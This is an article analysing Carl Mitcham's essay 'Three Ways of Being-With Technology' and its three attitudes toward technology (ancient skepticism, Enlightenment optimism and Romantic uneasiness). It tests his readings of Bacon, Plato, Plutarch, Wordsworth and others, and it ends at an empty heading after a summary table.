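# Carl Mitcham's Essay "Three Ways of Being-With-Technology"

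## The essay's origin, question and method, 1989 to 1994

"Three Ways of Being-With Technology," an essay by the American philosopher Carl Mitcham, describes three attitudes that Western thinkers have taken toward technology. Ancient skepticism is the view that technology is necessary but dangerous, and Enlightenment optimism is the view that it is good in itself. Romantic uneasiness combines admiration for technology as a human creation with fear that people carry it too far. Mitcham compares the three attitudes on the will to make things, the effects of making and using them, the knowledge gained in doing so, and the reality of the things made.

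Mitcham, born in 1941, is professor emeritus at the Colorado School of Mines and was the first president of the Society for Philosophy and Technology, according to *Carl Mitcham*, a biographical page from St. Petersburg Polytechnic University. He also distinguished "engineering" philosophy of technology, the analysis of technology from the inside, from "humanities" philosophy of technology, the study of what technology means for the rest of human life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* takes up this distinction. The essay belongs to the humanities side, and its evidence comes almost entirely from philosophy, scripture and poetry.

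### Versions of the text

The essay appeared first in Spanish. *Referencia bibliográfica de Ormiston, Gale*, an entry in Herder Editorial's online encyclopedia of philosophy, records a translation in the Barcelona journal *Anthropos*, number 94/95, in 1989. The translation is easy to confuse with Mitcham's separate book *¿Qué es la filosofía de la tecnología?* (1989), published by a press also named Anthropos. The English text followed in 1990, on pages 31 to 59 of *From Artifact to Habitat*, a collection that Gayle Ormiston edited for Lehigh University Press.

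Mitcham then revised the essay and made it the epilogue, pages 275 to 299, of *Thinking through Technology* (1994), his general introduction to the field. In the acknowledgments he says he extensively revised all the earlier material in the book. The essay's opening changed only a little. The Frailest Thing (2013), a blog on technology and culture, quotes what appears to be the earlier wording, in which the question of priority between humanity and technology has no "straightforward or unqualified answer" and Mitcham proposes "to outline three forms" of the relationship. The 1994 version replaces "unqualified" with "definitive" and the outline with "a structural examination". The latter phrase implies a fuller analysis than an outline, in which each relationship has parts that correspond to those of the others.

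The essay has since been used mainly in teaching. Robert Scharff and Val Dusek included it in their anthology *Philosophy of Technology*. Cloos (2005), in *A Historically Grounded, Robust Anthology*, judged the first edition, which has fifty-five selections, suitable for a graduate seminar or an undergraduate course. The reading notes in Igniting the Torch's *Philosophy of Technology* (2009) show the essay as chapter 42 of that edition, dated 1990. Scharff and Dusek (2014) moved it to chapter 45 in the second edition, in a part on technology as social practice. GSU (2016), a teaching page at Georgia State University, reproduces the essay's summary table from the second edition, and the entries it gives match those of the 1994 epilogue word for word. If the anthology follows the 1990 text, as the 1990 date suggests, the table did not change in the revision.

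In the 1994 book, the epilogue follows four long chapters, one each on technology as object, knowledge, activity and volition, so readers already know the headings under which Mitcham compares the three attitudes. The anthology prints the comparison without those chapters.

### The question of which comes first

The epilogue opens with an old puzzle about whether humanity or technology is primary. People control technology in the sense that they choose which tools and buildings to have, but those tools and buildings also structure their lives. Mitcham quotes Winston Churchill on the plans for a new Parliament building: "We shape our buildings; thereafter they shape us." Mitcham is asking which is primary in logic, if not in time, meaning which of the two explains the other.

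Mitcham calls this a chicken-and-egg question. People who choose a tool have grown up among earlier tools, which shaped their habits and wants. But the makers of those earlier tools chose them too, so the regress has no obvious end.

A common answer to the question of whether humanity or technology has priority is that each shapes the other. Mitcham does not call this false, but he objects that it explains very little, because "mutual relationship is not some one thing." Parent and child, husband and wife, and fellow citizens all stand in mutual relationships. He lists these pairs without comment, but they differ in who depends on whom and who may refuse whom. A parent brings a child into being and for years makes decisions on its behalf, and the dependence may later run the other way. Citizens did not make one another, and in principle they meet as equals under a common law. Mitcham therefore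 drops the question of priority and asks what forms the relationship between humanity and technology has taken.

The comparison with families and citizens has a weak point, because both parties to a marriage have a view of it, whereas the three ways that Mitcham goes on to describe are all views from the human side. These views cover how people have understood technology and what they have thought it proper to do about it, and two societies with the same machines could differ in both. They also do not establish how much machines alter their users. Mitcham has replaced a question about causes with one about attitudes, so he needs a reason to treat an attitude as a way of living with technology rather than a mere opinion about it, and he looks for one in Heidegger.

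### Being-with, from people to technics

Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927) starts from the claim that people find themselves already in a world and busy with things, rather than starting as isolated minds that later make contact with an outside world. Heidegger calls this condition being-in-the-world and analyzes it into three equally basic aspects: the world, the relation of being in it, and the being who is in it. His ultimate aim was to recover the question of what it means to be at all. Mitcham sets that aim aside and keeps the part of the analysis that concerns tools and other people.

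A carpenter picks up a hammer and uses it without first inspecting its weight and inferring what it is for. In Heidegger's terms, the hammer is "ready-to-hand", one item in a network of nails, boards and jobs to do. A natural object under scientific study is only "present-at-hand", something to observe. Other people also belong to the carpenter's network, since the hammer may be a workmate's and the roof will cover somebody's bed. They are like the person who notices them, rather than equipment or specimens. Mitcham quotes Heidegger as saying that "they are there too, and there with it." Heidegger calls this sharing of a world with others being-with. It is a relation among people, though they notice it through practical work.

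Mitcham changes Heidegger's concept of being-with in two ways. First, his subject is being-with technology, whereas Heidegger's was being with other people *through* technology. Second, Heidegger finds being-with in the act of working, as an immediate presence that comes before reflection. Mitcham replies that people also share a world in their ideas, because they deal with one another and with things through those ideas. A society's ideas can come to surround its technics (Mitcham's word for the tools, artifacts and practical skills themselves) and form a *logos*, or reasoned account, of them. Mitcham reads the word "technology" this way, as technics plus *logos*, though elsewhere in the same book he uses it simply for the making and using of artifacts.

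The appeal to ideas supplies the missing reason. If people use tools according to a shared understanding of what tools are for and what they threaten, then a change in that understanding also changes how people live with tools. Mitcham grants that most people never spell this understanding out and that it often takes the form of myth. Philosophy interrupts it by stating and arguing for what everyone took for granted, so that others have to accept it on new grounds or give it up.

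Both changes have drawbacks. Heidegger used being-with to set people apart from tools, and Mitcham applies the word to tools. For Heidegger, even a castaway alone on an island has being-with, so it can't be a position that people adopt or abandon. Mitcham's three ways are positions that people argue for, and some people have converted from one to another. He concedes at the end of the epilogue that his path is "not wholly consistent with Heidegger's own analysis or intentions". He mainly keeps the starting point that the relation deserves study before either of its terms, which a reader can accept even if they find Heidegger unpersuasive.

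Because Mitcham looks for the human relation to technology in articulated thought, he takes his evidence from writers, and the epilogue draws on Xenophon, Plato, Bacon, Hume and Wordsworth. What a Greek potter or a Lancashire weaver thought about tools enters only so far as such writers can represent them. Mitcham assumes that they can, on the ground that philosophers state what others hold without stating it. He gives no independent support for this, and it is probably the largest assumption in the essay.

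### Ideal types

Mitcham presents the three attitudes as "ideal types", a term from the sociologist Max Weber. An ideal type is a deliberately simplified description that exaggerates some features of its subject and omits others to make real cases easier to compare. "Ideal" does not imply approval, and no actual person or period has to match the type exactly. Economists, for example, use the model of a perfectly competitive market to see how, and how far, real markets depart from it.

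A type fails when it stops being useful, for example when most of the interesting cases fall between the types, or when the features it groups together turn out to occur separately in practice. One Greek author who praised inventors does not refute the ancient type, and Mitcham himself cites a celebration of human skill in Sophocles. The types also appear outside the periods they are named after. Mitcham finds the ancient attitude again in the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who resolved in 1947 to publish nothing more that militarists could use to do harm.

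Mitcham calls his descriptions "historicophilosophical", and some of his claims in the epilogue are purely historical. He writes that the ancient attitude held back rapid technical expansion in the West for about two thousand years, and that a new optimism brought together the geographic, economic, political, military and scientific causes of industrialization in eighteenth-century England. These causal claims can be wrong even if the types are useful for sorting opinions.

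### The four aspects and the case of a railway

Mitcham compares the three attitudes under headings that predate the essay. He had published a long article called "Types of Technology" in 1978, and he reworked it for the second half of the 1994 book. Other philosophers had already divided the subject. Stanley Carpenter, for example, distinguished technology as object, as knowledge and as process. Mitcham derives his own list by asking where technology appears in relation to a human being: in the mind as knowledge, in what the body does as activity, and in the world as objects. He adds a fourth aspect, volition or will, because a person's inner life also includes wanting and intending. In his diagram, knowledge and volition are inside the human being and lead to activities, which lead to objects. He calls the scheme provisional and bases it on common sense.

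A railway shows how the aspects differ. As an object, it consists of track, locomotives, bridges and signals. Mitcham restricts this aspect to material things whose working depends on what they are made of. The railway company is therefore not a technological object in the primary sense, and neither is the wording of the timetable, which would work as well on a screen as on paper.

The railway as knowledge includes the driver's feel for braking on a wet slope, which the driver may be unable to put into words, as well as the rules in the signaling manual and the theory of heat behind the steam engine. As activity, it divides into making and using. Surveyors, laborers and fitters make the railway, drivers run it, passengers and shippers use it, and people rearrange their towns around the station. Volition is whatever motivated all this, such as a wish to make a profit, move troops quickly or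 make distance matter less. Two countries might lay identical track with equal skill and differ only in their motives.

In the epilogue, Mitcham pairs each aspect with a different branch of philosophy. Volition goes with "transcendence", the question of how human striving relates to God, nature or anything else above it. Activity goes with ethics, knowledge with epistemology (the theory of knowledge), and objects with metaphysics (the theory of what is real). A critic of the railway could therefore have at least four separate complaints. It may be arrogant to want to abolish distance at all. Riding and working on trains may make people worse, or weaken their ties to one another. The engineer's knowledge may be a lesser kind than the knowledge of how to live. Or a viaduct may be in some sense less real than the valley it crosses. This last complaint is the strangest to modern readers, and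 Mitcham has to explain it the most.

Mitcham admits that the complaints overlap in practice. In the closing pages of the epilogue, he gives the example of Heidegger's observation that in using public transport or reading a newspaper, every person becomes like the next. Tools first reveal other people to us, and then some tools make those people indistinguishable. This complaint is about activity, because it concerns what using a thing does to its users, but it is hard to state without also saying something about what a person is.

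Mitcham deliberately leaves the opening puzzle undecided, so his scheme is equally open to determinists and believers in human freedom. A determinist can give the controlling role to objects or ideas, arguing that once the line is open, the timetable determines the town's daily routine. Someone who believes in human freedom can start from volition and point out that somebody wanted the line and could have wanted something else.

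## Ancient skepticism and Enlightenment optimism

Mitcham pairs ancient skepticism with Enlightenment optimism on each of the four aspects, with a modern writer answering a Greek argument. Their first disagreement is about a distinction that Mitcham finds in Xenophon, the soldier and historian who wrote recollections of his teacher Socrates.

### Whether to act and how to act

Xenophon's Socrates separates the question of how to do something from the question of whether to do it. People can learn how to build, forge metal, farm, calculate or command an army, and he says they should not ask the gods about anything they could settle by counting or measuring. But a farmer who has mastered planting still cannot tell whether there will be a crop to harvest. Because skill does not reveal how things will turn out, Socrates tells people to ask the gods whether to use it.

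He also put questions about justice, piety and moderation before questions about the workings of nature. People who studied the heavens seemed to him to imagine that they could make wind and rain whenever they chose once they knew the laws of nature. He wanted his companions to acquire moderation before they became orators, businessmen or inventors, because he thought ability without moderation only equipped people to do more wrong.

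Socrates argues that people who use tools act under uncertainty, which technical expertise does not remove. He is not hostile to the tools themselves. The argument also works without the gods. An engineer may know exactly how to dam a valley but have no special authority on whether to dam it.

Francis Bacon (1561–1626), the English statesman and philosopher whom Mitcham treats as the founder of the optimistic view, agrees that divine counsel should guide human undertakings, but thinks God has already given it. On Mitcham's reading, Bacon believes God has instructed humanity to relieve its own suffering by technical means. This permanently settles whether to act and leaves only questions of how.

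### The will to make things

Mitcham finds the ancient suspicion of the will to technology in the stories of Babel, Prometheus and Icarus. He takes them to mean that technics can cut people off from a larger order they ought to trust, whether they call it nature or Providence. Farming is less open to this charge than any other art, because farmers have to work with soil and seasons that nobody controls. Xenophon's Socrates calls the Earth a goddess who teaches justice to those able to learn it. Plato, Aristotle, Thomas Aquinas and Thomas Jefferson all praise farming on similar grounds.

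Bacon therefore had to show that the wish to command nature was not impious. In *The Great Instauration*, his 1620 plan for rebuilding all the sciences, he argued from Genesis that the knowledge of nature Adam used to name the animals was innocent. He attributed the Fall to the "proud desire of moral knowledge", the wish to judge good and evil independently of God. This reverses Socrates' ranking, making natural science the safe pursuit and moral speculation the risky one. According to Mitcham, it was also a new use of scripture. Jews and Christians had long located the image of God in the soul, the intellect or the capacity for love, and nobody before the early Renaissance took the doctrine as a call to technical work.

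Later writers kept the mandate but attributed it to nature. Immanuel Kant wrote in 1784 that nature "has willed" that human beings use their own reason to produce everything beyond their animal existence. Jean d'Alembert, introducing the French *Encyclopedia* in 1751, argued more modestly that society should stop despising the manual workers who serve it. He blamed the low standing of the mechanical arts on their association with the lower classes.

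Mitcham's quotation from Bacon's preface leaves out a warning that comes a few lines later. Bacon tells readers to seek knowledge for the benefit of life, not for profit, fame or power, and to "perfect and govern it in charity". He adds that the angels fell from lust for power and man from lust for knowledge. So Bacon's permission depends on motive. This condition resembles Socrates' demand for moderation more than Mitcham's contrast suggests, although Bacon gives no way to tell whether an inventor has met it.

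### Luxury, medicine and trade

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates describes a simple community that Glaucon dismisses as a "city of pigs". Socrates replies that it is the healthy city, and that a city with couches, perfume and sweets is feverish. The feverish city needs more arts to supply its wants, and then more people to practice them. The underlying argument about character is that excellence is difficult, and people used to comfort learn to prefer what is easy, for themselves and for others.

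Medicine is Plato's harshest example. Socrates complains that the doctors of his day draw out death, giving the unhealthy long and wretched lives and letting them have children like themselves. Mitcham remarks that the complaint applies even more strongly to modern medicine. He does not consider the obvious reply, that many patients would rather have such a life than none.

He also credits Plato with a warning about technical change. Once change becomes normal in the arts, it spreads into people's habits, then into business, and finally into the laws. Since laws work best when people obey from habit, constant change makes the state rely more on force. The passage, from Book 4 of the *Republic*, is weaker evidence than Mitcham suggests, because Plato is discussing innovation in music and poetry. The Greeks counted these among the arts, but innovation in them is different from innovation in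 tools such as looms. Plato does say shortly before that wealth breeds luxury, idleness and a taste for novelty, which is closer to Mitcham's point.

Bacon accepted this argument for politics but not for the arts and sciences. He wrote that political change is dangerous even when it is for the better, because states rest on authority and opinion. The arts and sciences rest on demonstration, so he thought they should be like mines, where the noise of new work comes from every side. Aristotle and Aquinas had noticed the same difference but took it as a reason for caution about the arts.

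Bacon's successors defended luxury itself. Saint-Lambert, in the *Encyclopedia*, held that a people's morals determine the character of its luxury, not the other way around. David Hume went further, claiming that ages of luxury are both "the happiest and the most virtuous". He argued that industry keeps people busy, and that they enjoy the work as well as what it buys. In his view, activity in the arts also stimulates the sciences, so a nation ignorant of astronomy is unlikely to weave perfect woolen cloth. As both advance, people become more sociable and put into work and trade the energy they might have spent on sectarian quarrels. Montesquieu observed that commerce and gentle manners occur together, and concluded that commerce cures destructive prejudices.

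These writers disagree largely about facts, and none of them had good evidence. Montesquieu's correlation between commerce and gentle manners could exist because gentle manners make commerce possible. Plato and Hume could both be right if prosperity makes people more tolerant of their neighbors but less able to bear hardship. They would still disagree about which effect matters more, and Hume's example of happy weavers would not settle that.

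### Craft knowledge and wisdom

In Book 7 of the *Republic*, Socrates asks which studies turn a student's mind toward the highest things. He rules out the crafts because they serve human opinions and desires or tend things that grow or that people put together. A craft exists to remedy some defect, so it directs attention to what is weak; a doctor sees more sick people than healthy ones. Love, by contrast, reaches toward what is better. Craftsmen may know their own business, but knowing it does not make them wise.

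Bacon instead faulted Greek wisdom because, like a boy, it "can talk, but it cannot generate". He argued that neither the bare hand nor the unaided mind achieves much without instruments. In his view, people learn about nature by intervening in it, and ultimately judge this knowledge by the works it makes possible. Denis Diderot's *Encyclopedia* article on art added that it is hard to master the theory of an art without practicing it, and equally hard to get far in the practice without theory.

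Mitcham summarizes Bacon's position as "What is true is what works." This oversimplifies Bacon, who distinguishes experiments "of light", which reveal causes, from experiments "of fruit", which yield something useful, and criticizes earlier experimenters for pursuing fruit. He compares those who rush for early results to Atalanta, the runner in Greek myth who lost a race by stopping for golden apples. He thinks useful works come in clusters, after patient research into causes.

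A reader could accept much of both positions, since Plato asks what knowledge makes a person wise and Bacon asks how people come to know nature. They conflict only where Bacon treats moral philosophy as barren because it produces no works, or where Plato treats the study of making as a distraction.

### Did Bacon want to torture nature?

Mitcham also attributes the quoted phrase "torturing of nature" to Bacon, citing the plan of *The Great Instauration*, but the word "torturing" does not appear in the English translation of that plan. Bacon proposes there to study nature "under constraint and vexed", when human hands have squeezed and molded it, because, he says, things reveal their nature more readily "under the vexations of art" than in freedom.

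The phrase has a long history among Bacon's critics. Discover's *Everybody Hates Francis Bacon, Part I* quotes the best-known modern version, by the historian Carolyn Merchant. She pointed to Bacon's involvement in witch trials as a legal official and argued that his imagery treats nature as a woman interrogated with mechanical devices. The scholar Peter Pesic disputes this in *Wrestling With Proteus*, which examines Bacon's use of the myth of Proteus, a shape-changing sea god who answers questions only when bound. Pesic reads the scene as a heroic struggle that tests both sides and has no slavish victim.

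Pesic (2008) reports in *Proteus Rebound* that Merchant later agreed that Bacon had not advocated torturing nature. She still held that the experimental method arose from human torture "transferred onto nature". Pesic answers that Bacon regarded witchcraft as superstitious or imaginary, and that his successors did not continue any program of abusing nature.

The trouble comes partly from translation. One older English version of Bacon's Proteus essay has the investigator "torture and vex" matter, while another has him "vex it and drive it to extremities". Both versions include the manacles, so the method isn't gentle even if Pesic is right to reject the word "torture". Mitcham should not have used the quotation marks, but his argument depends only on the claim that people learn more from nature by forcing it than by watching it, and Bacon plainly makes that claim.

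### Beds, trees and machines

Ancient writers also ranked artifacts below natural things. Aristotle gives the example of a buried wooden bed, which would grow into a tree if it sprouted. The wood has its own tendency to grow, but a carpenter imposed the bed's form on it, and the wood does nothing to maintain or reproduce that form. In a living thing, form and matter belong together, and their union gives the thing an end of its own. An artifact lacks this unity, so people can impose many uses on it.

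Aristotle therefore distinguishes two kinds of art. Medicine, teaching and farming help nature to do more fully what it could do by itself. Construction makes things that nature would never produce. Those who practice the first kind can take guidance from the health or growth they serve, but builders must find guidance elsewhere.

Mitcham pairs this with Plato's three beds. A god makes one bed, carpenters make copies of it, and painters make pictures of the copies, each a step further from reality. But the god's bed is the form of a bed, the single pattern that all beds share, not a natural object like a tree. In Plato's scheme a particular tree is also a copy of a pattern. The passage therefore ranks carpentry below the forms but not below natural objects, and only Aristotle supports that second ranking.

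Mitcham's modern example has a similar difficulty. He contrasts a handmade clay plate, heavy and textured like a stone, with light, uniform Tupperware. This is a contrast between careful and careless treatment of materials. Aristotle's argument about the bed applies to both dishes, since neither would grow into new dishes if buried.

Modern thinkers replied that natural things have no ends. Bacon held that searching for purposes corrupts the sciences, except in the study of human action. Thomas Hobbes, Bacon's former secretary, called nature the art by which God made and governs the world. He described the heart as a spring, the nerves as strings and the joints as wheels. Julien Offray de La Mettrie concluded in 1748 that man is a machine and that the universe contains only one substance, "variously modified".

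If they are right, nature has no goals for art to help it reach. A farmer then rearranges matter just as a clockmaker does, and Aristotle's distinction between cultivation and construction disappears. Mitcham points out that this metaphysics supports the modern view of the will, since it removes a limit that inventors would otherwise have to respect. But the lack of purposes in the universe is not itself a reason to build or to refrain from building.

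### Who has to make the case

The ancients and Bacon assign the burden of proof differently. For the ancients, technics are "guilty until proven innocent or necessary", so anyone who wants a new device has to justify it. Uncertainty about the results counts against the device, and Mitcham's ancients accept only survival as an excuse. Bacon favors acting by default because doing nothing also leads to harm. As he wrote in his essay on innovation: "He that will not apply new remedies must expect new evils". An objector therefore has to show why people should forgo the remedy, and uncertainty about the results is not enough.

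Suppose two towns consider a new medicine whose long-term effects nobody knows. A town of Mitcham's ancients would require the doctor to show that patients cannot do without it, while a Baconian town would require anyone who objects to show that it does harm. If the evidence is thin enough, the burden of proof determines each town's decision, even if both have the same evidence.

Bacon's side could defend this default by claiming that inventions do more good than harm on average. Mitcham grants that Bacon sometimes argues this way, crediting printing, gunpowder and the compass with more good than all philosophical debate and political reform. But Mitcham thinks the commitment ultimately rests on something close to a deontological principle, a duty that holds regardless of its consequences. In Bacon's view, God has commanded the relief of suffering through technology, so consequences that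 look dangerous don't cancel the obligation. Mitcham's evidence is that Bacon "never even considers" judging technical projects on their individual merit.

### Bacon's secrets and Daedalus

That proof fails as worded. *The New Atlantis* (2019 edition), Bacon's unfinished story, describes a research institute called Salomon's House on an unknown island. Its fellows work on stronger cannon, new mixtures of gunpowder and fires that burn in water. They also discuss which inventions to publish, and swear an oath to conceal the rest. They reveal some of these secrets to the state and withhold others. Every day they pray for help in turning their labors to "good and holy uses", which suggests that they don't expect good use to follow automatically.

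Bacon is franker about harm in his essay on the myth of Daedalus, the craftsman who built the labyrinth. He writes that the mechanical arts serve religion and ordinary life but also supply instruments of lust, cruelty and death, and that poisons and guns exceed the Minotaur in savagery. He offers two reasons not to despair, both based on consequences. First, the inventor of the labyrinth also devised the thread that led out of it, so the arts can prevent harm as well as cause it. Second, laws against the arts work badly because people keep practicing the forbidden ones in secret.

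Other evidence supports Mitcham. In *Novum Organum* 1.129, the aphorism that praises human empire over nature, Bacon raises the objection that people may turn the arts to wickedness and luxury. He answers that the same is true of wit, courage, strength, wealth and even light. He says that humanity should recover its right over nature and that sound reason and true religion will govern its use, but he does not make the recovery conditional on their governing it first.

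Consistent with this, the fellows of Salomon's House invent first and then deliberate about what to publish. Bacon does not give their criteria, so danger may not be the main one. He seems to think that inquiry needs no case-by-case permission but that release sometimes does. On this reading, Mitcham's shift in the burden of proof holds for research but not for the spread of inventions. In Bacon's story, a small body of experts controls that spread, and they do not have to answer to the public or, in some cases, to the state.

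### Archimedes and Norbert Wiener

Mitcham uses the mathematician Archimedes, who died in 212 BCE after helping to defend Syracuse against Rome, to illustrate the ancient arguments. Citing Plutarch, he writes that Archimedes was too high-minded to build devices except under military necessity, and that even then Archimedes left no treatise on them because of "a salutary fear" that people would misuse his weapons.

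Plutarch's *Life of Marcellus* does report that Archimedes refused to leave a treatise on his machines, but it gives a different motive. Archimedes thought engineering, and every art that serves the needs of life, "ignoble and vulgar". He preferred studies that owed nothing to necessity, and he asked for his grave to be marked with a cylinder enclosing a sphere and the ratio between them. The "necessity" is doubtful too. Plutarch writes that the king of Syracuse, impressed by a demonstration, persuaded Archimedes to build engines for every kind of siege. The king spent most of his life at peace and never used them, but they were ready when the Romans came.

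Plutarch's Archimedes still illustrates one ancient argument, that craft knowledge is inferior to wisdom, but not the fear that it will be misused. Either attitude can lead someone to stay silent about engineering. However, someone who despises engineering has no reason to object to dangerous machines more than to harmless ones, and Archimedes used his against the Roman fleet without any recorded scruple.

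Mitcham's modern parallel, Norbert Wiener's vow to withhold work of military use, is a better example of his point. Wiener, who founded cybernetics, had worked on military problems in the Second World War. When an aircraft company researcher asked for a copy of a wartime report, Wiener declined, and in 1947 he published his refusal under the title "A Scientist Rebels". This was Socrates' distinction in practice, since Wiener knew how to do the work but denied that this settled whether to pass it on. He also put the burden of proof on the people asking for it. But Mitcham also presents Archimedes as a precedent for Wiener "twenty-three hundred years before", which Plutarch's text does not support.

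### Two thousand years of restraint

Mitcham's largest historical claim in this part of the epilogue is that ancient skepticism "effectively limited rapid technical expansion" in the West for about two thousand years. To support the link between ideas and industry, he argues in a note that imported hardware, scientific knowledge, and political decisions cannot industrialize a country without key elements of Western culture. He cites the difficulties of Maoist China and Islamist Iran, and the success of westernized Japan. These cases concern the adoption of an existing industrial system, so they do little to explain why Greeks and Romans did not invent one. China has also since become the world's largest manufacturer.

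Bacon's own account suggests that many craftsmen kept improving their methods even if distrust of technology dominated Western culture until the end of the Middle Ages, as Mitcham holds. In 1620 Bacon wrote that philosophy stands still like a statue, while the mechanical arts are "continually growing and becoming more perfect". Printing, gunpowder and the compass had all reached Europe before he began to write. Mitcham can fairly reply that he wrote "rapid" expansion, but then he needs evidence that the philosophers' distrust kept the pace slow, rather than cheap labor, poor transport or a lack of theory.

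The historian Moses Finley came closest to providing such evidence in 1965, when he argued that the Greeks and Romans made few technical advances and were slow to use the ones they had, such as the water mill, partly because wealthy landowners had little interest in productivity. Kevin Greene replied in 2000 that archaeologists had since found much wider use of mills and other devices than Finley supposed. Greene's evidence doesn't show that ancient growth was rapid by industrial standards, but it leaves less stagnation for a skeptical attitude to explain. Finley's explanation also concerns landowners' economic outlook rather than the fear that technology corrupts the soul.

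## Romantic uneasiness and the objections of later readers

The English Romantic poets, unlike Plato and Bacon, had seen factory districts, and Mitcham takes their mixed response as his third attitude. Scholars usually describe Romanticism, a movement in European literature and thought that flourished in the early nineteenth century, as a reaction against modern science. Mitcham argues that it was also the first self-conscious questioning of modern technology.

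### Wordsworth on industry

Mitcham's main evidence is William Wordsworth's long poem *The Excursion* (1814). In book 8 the speaker exults at the "intellectual mastery exercised / O'er the blind elements", a sentiment Bacon would have shared. But he also grieves at the "outrage done to nature" and thinks the arts are weak unless virtue supports them, a view close to that of Xenophon's Socrates. In book 9 he describes a factory child as "the senseless member of a vast machine". He grants that country children also suffer ignorance and hunger, but the new evils trouble him more because people chose them. He concludes that the arts are "in themselves beneficent and kind, / But all too fondly followed and too far."

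Mitcham places the poem's grief "in the midst of this exultation", though the grieving lines come about fifty lines before the exulting ones. The speaker is also a character, a retired pedlar called the Wanderer, whose views are close to Wordsworth's own. Neither point affects the ambivalence. More importantly, Mitcham omits a definite reform that the poem proposes. He writes that the ancients called for specific limits on technics, while the Romantics offered "no clear outcome other than a critical uneasiness". Yet later in book 9 the Wanderer asks the state to bind itself by law to teach every child to read, which would help the children he has just described.

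Mitcham finds two Romantic positions on the will to make things. Some writers ground technology in nature, as the Enlightenment did, but they think of nature as a living thing that strives to develop, so making things is one way life expresses itself. In an 1835 sonnet on steamboats, viaducts and railways, Wordsworth calls such works nature's "lawful offspring" despite their "harsh features". Other writers separate technology from both God and nature and ground it only in the human will to power.

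In either case the danger is that one kind of creativity crowds out the others, whereas the ancients feared that technology would turn people away from the gods. The remedy would be some kind of balance, but the Romantics do not say how much technology is too much. Wordsworth judged case by case. Nine years after publishing the sonnet, he campaigned against a railway to Windermere, near his home in the Lake District.

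### Luxury and the loss of feeling

Jean-Jacques Rousseau (1712–1778) attacked the arts before the Industrial Revolution began. In his prize-winning 1750 *Discourse on the Sciences and Arts*, he argued that "true courage falls away" as the arts improve and luxury spreads. This resembles Plato's complaint about comfort, but Mitcham thinks Rousseau had different ideals. Rousseau calls Bacon "perhaps the greatest of philosophers" and traces moral philosophy to human pride. He admires people who act decisively, even conquerors such as the Goths who took Rome, and complains that civilized countries have a thousand prizes for fine discourses and none for good actions. On Mitcham's reading, Rousseau shares Bacon's wish for effective action but objects that scientific reason weakens the feelings and commitment that such action needs.

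Mitcham overstates Rousseau's distance from the ancients. In the same work, Rousseau quotes Socrates against poets and artists and prefers Sparta to Athens. He praises Bacon, Descartes and Newton as rare minds who needed no teachers, but he wants most people to stay out of the sciences altogether, though Bacon's program of organized research needed many ordinary workers.

Mitcham extends the argument about feeling from individuals to society with an 1801 letter to the politician Charles James Fox, in which Wordsworth deplores "a rapid decay of the domestic affections" among the poor and blames the spread of manufactures. Hume, by contrast, had expected industry to make people more sociable. Mitcham's quotation omits a passage in which Wordsworth also blames workhouses, soup shops, heavy taxes on postage, and wages that had fallen behind the price of necessities. Several of these causes are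 matters of government policy.

Mitcham also cites William Blake's poem "London" (1794) for the dehumanizing effects of factory labor, but it is a poor example because its sufferers are chimney sweeps, soldiers and prostitutes. His other example, Charles Dickens's *Hard Times* (1854), is set in a mill town and fits much better. The claim that technology weakens social bonds is the easiest part of the Romantic case to test against evidence. Wordsworth's letter can't settle it, because machinery, low wages and harsh poor relief all reached the same families at about the same time.

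### Imagination against reason

Enlightenment writers expected reason to free people from material limits. The Romantics replied that it had not, as the industrial towns showed, and that relying on reason alone also confined people in a way. In Blake's prophetic poem *Milton* (1804), Satan keeps the mills turning day and night and rules the "Starry Hosts", the heavens that Newton had explained. In the opening lyric, the speaker promises a "Mental Fight" until Jerusalem stands in England, where "dark Satanic Mills" stand now.

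Samuel Taylor Coleridge, Wordsworth's friend and collaborator, supplied the theory. He distinguished two kinds of imagination. The primary imagination is at work in all human perception and repeats God's act of creation on a finite scale. The secondary imagination works with the conscious will and breaks experience up "in order to re-create". If Coleridge is right, people are already making something when they perceive, and reason works on material that imagination has provided.

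This gives the Romantics something in common with both earlier attitudes. Like Plato, they rank technical knowledge below a higher kind, but their higher kind is creative, while Plato's is the contemplation of unchanging forms. Like Bacon, they hold that people learn through activity, though they disagree with him about which activity matters. Mitcham adds that liberating the imagination can alter the historical conditions of technical work, and he describes a "visionary, imaginative" socialism as the Romantics' answer. He does not explain how a change in imagination would shorten the working day.

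Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) shows both attraction to technology and fear of it. A student builds a living creature, recoils from it and abandons it. Mitcham takes the novel to suggest that what is hateful in technology needs love, the emotional counterpart of an expansive imagination, and that ancient limits on invention would not redeem it. The novel partly supports him, since the creature says that misery made him a fiend. But the dying Frankenstein also gives a ship's captain the ancient advice to avoid ambition, even in science, then half withdraws it because another person may succeed where he failed. Mitcham doesn't use this speech, though it may be the best example of Romantic uneasiness in the novel.

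### The sublime

The Romantics agreed with the Enlightenment that nature and artifacts work by the same principles, but they reversed the explanation. Hobbes had explained the heart as a spring, while the Romantics explained machines as a diminished form of life. They also saw nature as constant change, where the ancients had seen stable forms and the Enlightenment a well-ordered mechanism. Lord Byron ends *Childe Harold's Pilgrimage* (1818) by addressing an ocean that is "boundless, endless, and sublime" and inspires "a pleasing fear".

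The philosopher and politician Edmund Burke analyzed this feeling in 1757. He connected beauty with love and society, and found it in small, smooth and delicate things. Mitcham's summary links Burke's idea of beauty to proportion, but Burke argued at length that proportion does not cause beauty. Burke traced the sublime to whatever can excite ideas of pain and danger, or affects people in a way similar to terror. Mitcham applies the term to modern technology, "from Hiroshima to Chernobyl". He thinks this mixture of attraction and repulsion may express what is unique in the Romantic attitude better than anything else.

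Burke also held that danger gives delight only at a distance and is simply terrible when it comes too close, a condition Mitcham omits. A nuclear explosion might be sublime to someone watching a film of it, but not to the people of Hiroshima. The sublime therefore describes how spectators feel about technology better than how workers and victims live with it.

In paraphrase, Mitcham's full comparison is as follows:

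| Aspect | Ancient skepticism | Enlightenment optimism | Romantic uneasiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will | Wanting technology tends to turn people away from God or the gods | God or nature intends people to pursue technology | Wanting technology is part of human creativity but tends to crowd out the other parts |
| Activity | Affluence undermines personal virtue, and technical change makes states less stable | Technical work makes individuals more sociable and creates public wealth | Technology gives people freedom but weakens the feelings they need to use it, and it loosens bonds of affection |
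| Knowledge | Technical information is not wisdom | People gain true knowledge by working on the world | Imagination and vision matter more than technical knowledge |
| Objects | Artifacts are less real than natural things, so they need guidance from outside | Nature and artifacts work by the same mechanical principles | Artifacts extend the process of life and reveal the sublime |

### Why Romanticism has not become a way of life

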